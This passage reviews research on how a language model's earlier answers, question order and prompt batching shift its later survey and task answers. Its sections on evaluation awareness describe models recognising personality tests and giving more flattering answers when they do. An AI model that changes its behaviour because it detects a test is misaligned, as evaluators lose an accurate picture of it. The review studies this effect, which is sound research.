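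In most of its answers, the model gave one option nearly all the probability. Kang calls a pair saturated if more than half of its measured probabilities are above 0.99 for one of the two options, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll barely helped, as 7 of the 8 pairs he tried this way were still saturated.

Saturation can hide an effect or exaggerate it. Suppose an earlier answer doubles the odds of a yes. A probability of 50% rises to 67%, which is easy to see, but a probability of 99.9% rises only to 99.95%, which is hard to detect. A stronger effect in the other direction might flip the answer completely, and would then look very large. When every answer is certain, the two answers in a given question order either always differ or never differ, so $q$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. For one pair, the survey-respondent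 instruction alone changed $q$ from −0.01 to −1.00.

The answer labels also mattered. Kang gave the model the 13 survey-style pairs twice, swapping the A and B labels the second time. The swap changed the result of the QQ equality test for four pairs. For one pair from a 1997 survey, $q$ was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 is far from both values.

Another pair satisfied the equality exactly despite a large order effect. With one question first, the model said yes to both 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time. With the other first, it always said no to both. Its two answers never disagreed in either order, so $q$ was zero, even though the order moved both rates by 39 points. A model that always repeats its first answer would produce the same pattern. The 39% is also misleading, because Kang's figures imply that it is the average of about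 68% under one labelling and 9% under the other.

Researchers often read a model's answer probabilities as survey results, taking a probability of 0.7 to mean 70% of some population. Kang's results make this hard to defend without first checking that the probabilities are spread out and that they hold when the labels change. Sampling the same model many times doesn't solve the problem, because all the answers come from one respondent. Combining different personas or models would be closer to a population, though opposite violations of the equality could then cancel out.

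Saturation can also make a model's answers look more stable than they are. A model that gives one option 99.9% of its probability will choose it in almost every run, and may seem unaffected by its history until a change of order flips the answer. It is unclear how common this is, because Kang tested only one small model with its reasoning switched off. He also doesn't identify the cause, which might be training that rewards decisive answers or strong preferences on these questions.

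### A housing survey in two orders

Sandhan and colleagues and the PERSIST researchers had already found that reordering items can change personality scores. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that question order can also change the conclusion of a policy experiment. They gave eight open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, the questions from a survey in which 843 Americans considered affordable housing at two sites, 2 miles and an eighth of a mile from home. The models played homeowners and renters of different political parties.

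Each site had eight questions, including one about support for the project on a scale from 1 to 4. Each model was due to complete 720 sessions, half starting with the nearby site and half with the distant site. A model therefore answered eight questions about the first site before it reached the second.

People supported the nearby project less than the distant one, by 0.47 points on average, and the drop was 0.285 points larger for owners than for renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this owner–renter difference, with 0.242, but its difference changed by 0.367 depending on which site came first. Since half of the sessions used each order, the difference must have been about 0.06 with the nearby site first and 0.43 with the distant site first. Neither is very close to the human figure of 0.285, so the model came close only because the two orders were averaged.

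Averaged over the two orders, distance seemed to change Qwen 2.5 7B's support by only 0.03 points, but the effect differed by 0.90 points between the orders. In one order, support must have been about 0.48 points higher for the nearby project, and in the other about 0.42 points higher for the distant one. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that distance didn't matter, while one who used a single order would find a strong effect whose direction depended on the order used.

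The order shift in the owner–renter difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in four of the eight models. It was 0.37 points for both Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, 0.16 for Mistral 7B and 0.10 for Gemma 3 12B. Among people, the shift was only 0.04 and could easily have been chance. Cai and colleagues warn that they never compared models and people directly, so these results don't establish that models are more sensitive to order. The human estimate is too imprecise to rule out shifts as large as those of Gemma and Mistral.

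The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In a typical subgroup, the variance of Qwen 2.5 14B's answers was a tenth of the human variance. A small shift that is easy to see in a model's sessions could therefore be lost in the noise of a human survey. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the gap is large enough that a direct test might well have found a difference, though that result would cover only one model and one survey.

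Cai and colleagues also changed how much came before the housing questions. Some sessions began with ten general questions, some with eight true-or-false questions about affordable housing, some with both and some with neither. Asking both sets rather than neither moved Qwen 2.5 14B's answers 0.29 points in favour of the nearby site. The difference between owners and renters didn't clearly change. Mistral 7B gave usable answers in only 171 of 720 sessions, and the only profiles with usable answers in every condition were Democrats, so its results couldn't represent the other parties.

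### More items in one prompt

The extra questions in the housing survey had their own subject matter, which could have affected the answers whatever their number. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied the number of items while keeping to a single instrument. They divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of between 1 and 20 items and started a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4 gave these average scores:

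| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every trait moved in the direction most people would prefer. Psychologists use the term social desirability bias for the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, a very large effect. With ten items per prompt, the change was already 0.71 points. At the same number of items, it was 0.67 points for Llama 3, 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.34 for GPT-3.5 and 0.12 for Llama 2.

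Salecha and colleagues think the bias arises because the model recognises that it's taking a personality test. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. But models that recognised the survey more often didn't always show a larger bias. GPT-3.5's answers shifted more than those of Claude 3 Haiku, which moved by only 0.22 points.

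Better evidence comes from telling GPT-4 outright that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers became more socially desirable even when the prompt contained a single item. The shift was about as large as when the prompt contained five items and didn't say they were from a survey. With one item, the model has no earlier answers to copy or stay consistent with, so repetition and self-consistency can't explain this part of the effect.

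The experiment used battery presentation, so the model saw all the questions before answering. In sequential presentation, the model would see evidence that it is being tested build up gradually. If recognizing the test makes its answers more flattering, its first few answers should be less flattering than its later ones, and most of the change should come within the first ten items or so. Shuffling the items across many runs would show whether this happens, since each item would sometimes come early and sometimes late.

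### Agreement and neutral answers

Some of these changes could also occur if the model agreed more with every item as the batch grew. To check this, Salecha and colleagues made two versions of the questionnaire, one with only ordinary items and one with only reverse-keyed items, which they wrote as negated statements. If the model agreed more in larger batches, a trait's score should rise in the first version and fall in the second.

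GPT-4's answers moved in the desirable direction in both versions, by 0.76 points in the first and 0.37 in the second. If agreement adds to the shift in one version and subtracts about the same amount in the other, averaging the two cancels it out:

$$\frac{0.76 + 0.37}{2} \approx 0.57$$

So agreement probably explains some of the shift, but not most of it. The calculation assumes the model understands negated statements as well as ordinary ones, which might not be true.

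These controls don't rule out another explanation. When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, four of its five trait averages were within about a third of a point of 3, the neutral midpoint. An assistant may give a noncommittal answer to a lone statement such as "Is talkative" with no stated purpose. A longer list, or an announcement that this is a personality survey, prompts the model to answer as someone with a personality. If training has given it a cheerful and conscientious manner, its answers will become more flattering even if it isn't trying to impress anyone. In that case, the single-item scores would be less informative than the scores from longer lists.

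### Health questionnaires

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found similar shifts in a setting where it's easier to ask which answers are more realistic. He told four OpenAI models to imagine being a random member of the public. They then filled in four health questionnaires, either one item at a time in separate conversations or all at once, with 100 trials of each. He ran the experiment in April 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced all four models. The ranges below cover the four models' average scores:

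| Questionnaire | Items presented alone | Whole questionnaire at once | Published human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (out of 21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | About 3 |
| Depression (out of 27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | About 3 |
| Alcohol problems | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (out of 100) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, presenting the items together made the answers significantly more desirable. The largest change was in GPT-4o mini's depression score, which fell from 17.5 to 5.6. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o's score hardly changed and GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking when the items were presented together.

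O'Malley interprets the shifts as social desirability bias, but all 14 also brought the score closer to the published human average. A random member of the public doesn't have moderate to severe depression, so the answers to isolated items were implausible. Presenting the whole questionnaire may have helped the models predict a typical respondent's answers. The comparison is rough, because the human averages come from particular populations and the prompt didn't specify an age, sex or country. Still, when the typical person is fairly healthy, more desirable answers aren't necessarily less accurate.

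Presenting the items together makes the test recognisable, but it also lengthens the prompt and mixes items of different kinds. O'Malley acknowledges that the design can't separate these explanations. He suggests surrounding a health item with neutral filler, to keep the prompt the same length while varying how obvious the test's purpose is.

### Instructions to make a good impression

Newer models can produce flattering profiles on request. In Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model answered once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one by one, the instruction to impress made the scores significantly more desirable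 in all 45 combinations of model and trait.

The researchers then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair was more accurate. They paired statements that were almost equally flattering, such as one about being organised and one about being imaginative, so that a respondent who wants to look good would gain little by choosing one over the other. With this forced-choice format, only 4 of the 45 shifts were still significant. The scores tracked the invented personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because 30 comparisons contain less information than 60 ratings.

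This doesn't show that the models would favor socially desirable answers without an instruction to make a good impression, and Okada and colleagues didn't vary the number of items. But varying it in their format could help explain Salecha and colleagues' result. If answers to matched pairs also changed as the number of items increased, a bias toward socially desirable answers would be an unlikely cause. If only the ordinary ratings changed, that bias would be a more likely cause, though a general move away from neutral answers could produce the same pattern.

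### Longer histories and test recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, and recent studies leave little doubt that current models have some of it. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged material from 13 benchmarks and scored above 0.75 at separating tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell from the internal activations of six open-weight models whether a prompt came from a test, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale.

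No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a longer history makes a model more likely to recognise an evaluation. The closest evidence is still Salecha and colleagues' experiment with models from 2023 and early 2024, which presented items together in one prompt rather than over several turns.

The cues that models use to recognise an evaluation may depend on model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that smaller models rely on the prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about its purpose. All the models they tested were fairly small, so this may not extend to the largest systems. If it does, repeating the same five answer options on every turn would mainly help small models recognise the test. A large model might recognise it from the first well-known personality item, in which case adding more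 items would make little difference.

Models that recognise a test don't necessarily change their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. GPT-4's reaction to being told about a Big Five survey may therefore be a poor guide to newer models, or self-descriptions may be easier to change than behaviour in a task.

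## Experiments that fix one earlier answer and trace it inside the model

Reordering a questionnaire changes both which questions the model has already seen and how it answered them. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the questions in place and changing an answer in the history. Sandhan and colleagues changed every earlier answer to neutral. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong changes a single word, then looks inside the model to find how that word affects the next answer.

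### Two conversations that differ by one word

Armstrong's questions concern 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups, such as nurses and politicians. Each category has its own six yes/no questions. For an activity, the model says whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby or dangerous. Six questions give $6 \times 5 = 30$ ordered pairs for each of the 120 entities, or 3,600 pairs in all.

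The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells the model to answer in one word as a random adult in an opinion survey. The user asks whether chess is a sport, and the transcript contains a planted answer of Yes in the model's turn. The user then asks whether chess is mainly a hobby. A second conversation is identical except that the planted answer is No, so any difference in the model's next answer must come from that one word.

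Armstrong did this with 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The models had between 0.5 billion and 73 billion parameters. Nineteen were instruction-tuned and three were base models.

He calls the effect of the planted word the coupling. If $P_Y$ is the probability that the model says Yes to the second question after a planted Yes, and $P_N$ is the same probability after a planted No, then

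$$\kappa = \log\frac{P_Y}{1-P_Y} - \log\frac{P_N}{1-P_N}$$

Each term is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No. Suppose the model says Yes to the second question 60% of the time after a planted No and 80% of the time after a planted Yes. The odds are 1.5 and 4, the log-odds are about 0.41 and 1.39, and the coupling is the difference, 0.98. The coupling is positive when the second answer moves towards the first and negative when it moves away.

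A log-odds $\ell$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, so the same coupling of 0.98 raises a probability of 99% to only 99.6%. Most of the answers were saturated, as in Kang's experiment. When Armstrong asked the second question on its own, the instruction-tuned models gave their preferred answer a probability of at least 0.99 in 23,050 of the 34,200 test cases.

In 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, the planted word changed the probability of Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. An average of 10 points could mean that every answer moves by 10 points, or that one answer in ten flips completely and the rest don't change. The second is probably closer to the truth, because so many of the answers are near-certain.

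### Answers that move away from the first one

If models simply repeated their last answer, every coupling would be positive. This was true only of Qwen3-0.6B, the second smallest model, where Yes was 71 percentage points more likely after a planted Yes than after a planted No. In the repetition model used for the Clinton–Gore poll, this difference equals the repetition rate $r$, so Qwen3-0.6B acted as if it repeated its first answer about 71% of the time. Firm standalone answers could have interfered with this repetition, but the model gave one with a probability of 0.9 or more on only 5 of its 1,800 test cases.

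In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half the pairs had a positive coupling. Plain copying can't produce that. It may still be one influence among several, because the base models looked much more like copiers than their instruction-tuned versions did:

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling, base version | Pairs with positive coupling, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 48% |
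| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 44% |

A negligible shift counts the same as a large one in these shares, so they show which way the answers tend to shift but not by how much.

A negative coupling can reflect consistency between answers rather than contrast in the pollsters' sense. For example, someone who has just said that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby.

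Logic can't be the whole explanation, though. Five of the six questions about social groups ask whether the group is honest, trustworthy, competent, respected or concerned for the public good. A Yes to any of these should make a Yes to the others more likely. These five questions form 20 of the 30 pairs for social groups, or about a sixth of the whole set. One model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had a positive coupling on only 12% of all pairs. If the test cases were spread evenly over the four categories, at least three in ten of these 20 pairs must have had a negative coupling, even if all the positive couplings were among them. So in some cases, calling a group honest or competent made the model less likely to say something else good about it.

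Another result from the same model gives a better reason to doubt that logic explains the couplings. When Armstrong replaced the survey instruction with one that told the model it was a helpful assistant, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%. Whether a sport can also be a hobby doesn't depend on who is answering. When he kept the survey respondent but turned the questions into true-or-false statements, the share was 18%, so the persona seems to matter more than the answer words. Perhaps the model predicts that a survey respondent will give a mixture of Yes and No, which makes it less likely to repeat the word it has just used, but Armstrong doesn't test this. Among the five other models he tried with both prompts, the largest change was in Qwen2.5-7B, from 44% to 62%.

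### A direction in the activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands, called activations. Armstrong recorded the activations at the planted answer when it was Yes and again when it was No, then subtracted the No list from the Yes list. The difference is the direction in which the activations change when the answer changes from No to Yes.

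Suppose a model has only two numbers per token, and they are (5, 2) after a Yes and (1, 2) after a No. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number depends on the answer.

Armstrong calculated a direction for each question and compared them in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The more similar the directions for two questions were, the higher their coupling tended to be. The rank correlation, measured on entities he had not used to choose the layer, was between .43 and .85 depending on the model. Larger models generally had higher correlations. After he controlled for similar wording and for how similar the activations already were before the answer, the correlations were still between .27 and .68.

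So if a Yes to "Is chess a sport?" and a Yes to "Is chess physically demanding?" change the activations in much the same way, a Yes to one should favour a Yes to the other more than it favours a Yes to an unrelated claim. A rank correlation only measures whether pairs with higher similarity tend to have higher couplings, so it can't establish Armstrong's claim that similarity predicts the sign of the coupling as well as its size. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of .70 even though only 19% of its couplings were positive. In such a model, similarity mostly separates strongly negative couplings from weakly negative ones.

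The correlation was also lowest for the answers that are easiest to change. It averaged .53 for second questions where the model's confidence was below 90%, and .75 where it was at least 99%.

### Removing the direction

A correlation leaves open whether the model uses the direction at all. To find out, Armstrong removed it and checked whether the coupling survived. He averaged the directions from many questions into one shared direction $u$, scaled to length 1, and replaced each token's activations $h$ with

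$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

where $h \cdot u$ measures how far the activations extend along the direction, and $m$ is the average of that measure over ordinary text. In the two-number example, $u$ is (1, 0). If $m$ is 3, then (5, 2) and (1, 2) both become (3, 2), and the model can no longer tell from these numbers whether it said Yes or No.

When Armstrong did this to every token across a range of layers, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, even when he analyzed confident and unconfident answers separately. Removing a random direction instead left between 75% and 106%. This is good evidence that nearly all of the carry-over effect depends on a single direction, and that this direction is much the same for chess, tomatoes and politicians.

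It is less clear that the direction represents a commitment, as Armstrong calls it. Because it is the same for every topic, it could just record that the last answer was Yes. It could also help the model choose between Yes and No in general, since Armstrong also removed it from the tokens of the second question. He accepts that it carries part of the model's overall tendency to say yes or no. When he removed it only at the planted answer and only in one layer, between 16% and 88% of the coupling remained, partly because later tokens had already picked up the answer by that layer.

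### How later answers use the direction

Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Armstrong ranked them by how much they contributed to the coupling. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models and in the base models, the top ten heads accounted for all of it. In the models with 70 billion weights or more, the top ten accounted for only 28–40%, so the coupling depended on many more components.

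He also pushed the activations a fixed distance towards Yes and recorded the effect on the second answer. The push made Yes less likely for 0–21% of questions in the three base models and 14–49% in their instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which comes from the same base model as Qwen3-4B, it did so for 96%. That model's heads also account for the effect of changing the system prompt, because the ten that mattered most under the survey prompt pushed the answers the opposite way under the assistant prompt.

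The size of the change that the first answer made along the shared direction barely predicted the coupling, but the second question's response to a push usually did. This fits the general lean away from Yes better than it fits logic, which should depend on both questions together. However, the similarity between the questions also helped predict the coupling, so the relation between them has some relevance.

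A carry-over effect found in one release of a model may reverse in the next, even when both come from the same base model.

Removing the direction to get rid of carry-over effects can damage the model. Armstrong measured the damage as the rise in perplexity on ordinary text, which was 9% or less in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity rose fifteenfold, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 23 percentage points. Most of the harm came from altering the first token, to which many models direct a large share of their attention regardless of what the token is. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, and the coupling stayed low.

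Even then, the removal changed some answers to questions asked on their own. Sixteen models kept at least 90% of their answers to such questions, but Qwen3-4B kept 66% and Qwen3-1.7B kept 60%. In those two models, the removal would distort a survey at least as much as many carry-over effects do.

### Planted answers and real ones

Armstrong wrote the first answers himself, including many that the model would hardly ever give. The same six questions appear in both positions, so about two thirds of the first questions were saturated as well. For those pairs, one of the two planted words had a probability of 1% or less, so the coupling compares a normal history with one that would almost never occur. This makes it a poor estimate of how much an answer would vary between real runs.

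A model may also treat a planted answer differently from one it produced. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained beyond the base stage recognise their own output and react to it. Answers the model produced itself can also have a strong effect. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the researchers let a model pick one of several options at random and put its pick in the history. Its later preference matched that pick in about 99% of cases. But that test repeated the same choice, whereas a questionnaire moves on to a new item.

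Armstrong's results come from a single preprint and cover only yes/no questions answered without reasoning first. On a five-point scale, a model could move part of the way towards an earlier answer, and one direction may not capture that.

### Showing and hiding a model's first answer

Another way to avoid artificial answers is to let the model answer, then ask again with its answer either visible or hidden. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The prompt for the final answer either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from an imaginary second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and was described as right 50% to 100% of the time.

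Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. That model changed its answer in 42.6% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 18.1% when it was visible.

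Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. The answer was Gemma's own guess, so seeing it again provided no new evidence and should not have raised confidence. When the answer was hidden and no advice was given, Gemma's confidence almost exactly matched an ideal Bayesian's, so the overconfidence came from seeing the answer in the transcript rather than from being asked twice.

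At least in some models, showing the earlier answer does less to prevent a change when another model disagrees. When given opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 39% of the time if the earlier answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. For GPT-4o, the figures were 84% and 88%, so seeing its earlier answer made little difference. Without advice, GPT-4o almost always kept a visible answer.

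Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was only copying its earlier answer. They asked which of two numbers was even, a task on which the model was always right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model dropped the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. This rules out copying regardless of the question, but the model could still favour its earlier answer when it doesn't know the right one, as was often the case with latitudes. Personality items may be more like the latitude questions, since they have no right answer for the model to know.

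### Whose answer it was

Authorship should separate self-consistency from inference about a respondent, because only self-consistency requires the earlier answers to be the model's own. Authorship matters in most of the models researchers have tested, but the size of the effect ranges from almost nothing to very large.

Kumaran and colleagues changed the prompt to say that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Showing that answer then no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. The final answer differed from the first in 33.2% of cases when the first was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the model has a drive for self-consistency. The result counts against simple repetition, because the same letter was still visible. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could be a reason to disregard its answer. Gemma did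 not generally disregard useless advice, though. When the prompt described an opposing adviser as right half the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma still usually switched unless it had been at least 77% confident.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, varied the author more directly. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale, found each model's preferred answer, and then told it that a different answer had been its own, the user's or another AI's. They counted how often the model came to favour the planted answer over its original preference:

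| Model | Described as the model's own | Described as the user's | Described as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the other five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the model's own answer and another AI's was much smaller, at 5 to 27 points. Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models, though release dates don't fully match the two groups. Phi-4 is one of these five but came out before DeepSeek-V3.2, which is in the other group. GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap, which is encouraging if OpenAI's later models resemble it.

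The wording of the cue made a large difference for GPT-4o, which adopted the planted answer 81% of the time when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", 13% without "your", and 24% with "your" but without "Note that". For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough, and for GPT-5.4 neither phrase mattered. These cues describe an earlier answer instead of placing it in the model's own turn, so they test whether a model accepts a claim in the prompt about what it answered before, and ordinary questionnaires don't include such claims.

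Once a model had adopted a planted answer, it no longer mattered who was said to have given it. When Wang and Koch then argued for the original preference, GPT-4o kept the planted answer about 24% of the time, regardless of the stated source.

Authorship has a much smaller effect on how models rate an answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) varied the stated author of the same proposed answer. Averaged over 40 model versions, an answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. When the proposed answer was wrong and the models could change it, all 34 versions in the comparison corrected every error under both labels. This comparison therefore couldn't show a difference between the labels, but one with harder questions might.

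The position of an error in the transcript seems to matter more than its label. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models are worse at correcting a mistake in their own output than the same mistake from an outside source. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5% for this failure across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that rate by 89.3%. So the models could often spot the mistake but continued from it anyway. Satla and Nagaraj asked their models directly for a final answer, which may have had the same effect as "Wait".

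Telling a model that it wrote an argument against its earlier answer can also make it more likely to abandon that answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had answered a factual question correctly, then showed it an argument for a wrong option. Across seven models, the argument changed the answer 48.7% of the time. When the prompt added that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session, the figure rose to 55.7%. The rate rose from 23% to 30% for GPT-5.1 and from 64% to 83% for Qwen3.5-4B. The added statement was true but misleading, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong option. They also had no matching condition in which the prompt named a different author, so part of the rise could come from mentioning any source.

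If the rise does come from authorship, models give extra weight to any text that appears to be their own, even if it contradicts what they have just said, which isn't quite the same as a tendency to stay consistent.

These authorship experiments all return to a question the model has already answered. Armstrong moves on to a different question, as a questionnaire does, but he always plants the first answer as the model's own. His experiment has no version in which the planted Yes is another respondent's answer, so there is no direct evidence on whether authorship affects carry-over from one item to the next.

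## Earlier answers in scored tasks and ordinary conversations

Sums and trivia questions have right answers, and student essays have human marks to compare with, so researchers can check whether a model does better or worse on these tasks when it reads its earlier answers. On a personality questionnaire, nobody can tell whether an answer changed by a carry-over effect is better or worse than the original.

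### A running total with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a task that is easy at every step. The prompt listed 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its value to a running total and reply with only the total. If the user first names "alarm", worth 88, and then "coach", worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

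Nearly all the models got the first step right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce about the same result ($0.955^{15} \approx 0.5$), but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong, so earlier mistakes don't automatically make later turns wrong.

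Accuracy could fall because the conversation is getting longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length of the history stayed the same while the error rate changed. The paper charts the accuracies without listing them, but the pattern is clear:

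| Models | Turn 100 after an error-free history | Turn 100 as the share of errors rises |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma 3, without reasoning | Below turn 1, though better in larger models | Falls further |
| Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | Near-perfect | Still falls |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | Stable | Stable, even if every earlier answer was wrong |

Sinha and colleagues call the effect of a model's earlier errors on its later answers self-conditioning. Larger models handle long conversations better, but size alone doesn't prevent self-conditioning.

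This decline is some of the best evidence that a model draws inferences from its earlier answers. Repeating an earlier answer can't explain it, since the right total changes on nearly every turn. Nor can staying consistent with the last total, because a model that added correctly to a wrong total would still get the turn right. But a transcript full of wrong totals looks like the work of someone who can't add, and a model that continues in character will make mistakes. A simpler possibility is that the wrong totals hide the rule the examples are supposed to demonstrate.

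The scoring would penalize a model for correcting an earlier error. Suppose the history gives the total as 60 instead of 57, and the next word is worth −64. By the paper's definition, −4 is correct and the true total, −7, is wrong. This penalty probably didn't cause the decline in models without reasoning, because even the largest of them couldn't reliably add more than about six values in one step and so could hardly have recalculated a total from a hundred words.

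The result for reasoning models is more puzzling. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. But without using the last total, a model would have to add up all the values again, and its answer wouldn't build on the planted total. Either the models used the last total in some way, or the scoring in this comparison differed from the definition.

How a model came to reason also seems to matter. Planted errors still affected Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to, but did not affect the Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If the transcript left out their earlier reasoning, the Gemma models stopped writing out their steps after a few turns and copied the format of their earlier short replies, despite an explicit instruction to do otherwise.

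Hiding the older turns helped Gemma 3 12B keep going for longer. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but it would fail on any task that requires information from the hidden turns.

### Removing the replies from real conversations

To keep a running total, a model needs at least one of its earlier answers. Ordinary conversations vary much more in how much the model needs its earlier answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) took 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with 5 to 10 exchanges, and had four models respond to the users' messages again. The models were Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model received either the whole conversation or one of four reduced versions, and GPT-5 judged whether the response based on the whole conversation or the one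 based on the reduced version was better.

The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the reduced version as with the whole conversation:

| What the model saw before the new message | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All user messages, with every reply removed | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
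| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

So the models needed something from the earlier replies, but rarely their full text. One reason is that 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that made sense on their own, such as a question about Python in a chat about something else.

"About as well" is a generous standard because it includes cases where the full conversation clearly won, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most 10 percentage points. A limit on response length may also have favoured the summaries. Qwen3-4B had only 1,024 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, and some of its responses broke off mid-sentence, according to GPT-5. Across the four models, summaries made the typical response about 25% shorter, so fewer responses would have reached the limit.

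Despite the paper's title, the replies in the main experiment came from whichever chatbot the user had originally been talking to, not from the models being tested. In a follow-up, Huang and colleagues put each model's own replies into the history. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B now did better without the replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave higher-quality responses with them. But the users' messages were still written in response to the original chatbot. If a user wrote "The second one is not working", the second item in the model's own reply might be a different one or might not exist. This mismatch makes a model's own replies look less useful than they would be in a live conversation.

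A model's earlier replies can also make its later answers worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a clustering method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. When the earlier reply was in the context, the model carried a UMAP setting over into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. The code was correct when that reply was left out. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. The most common kind was sticking to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else.

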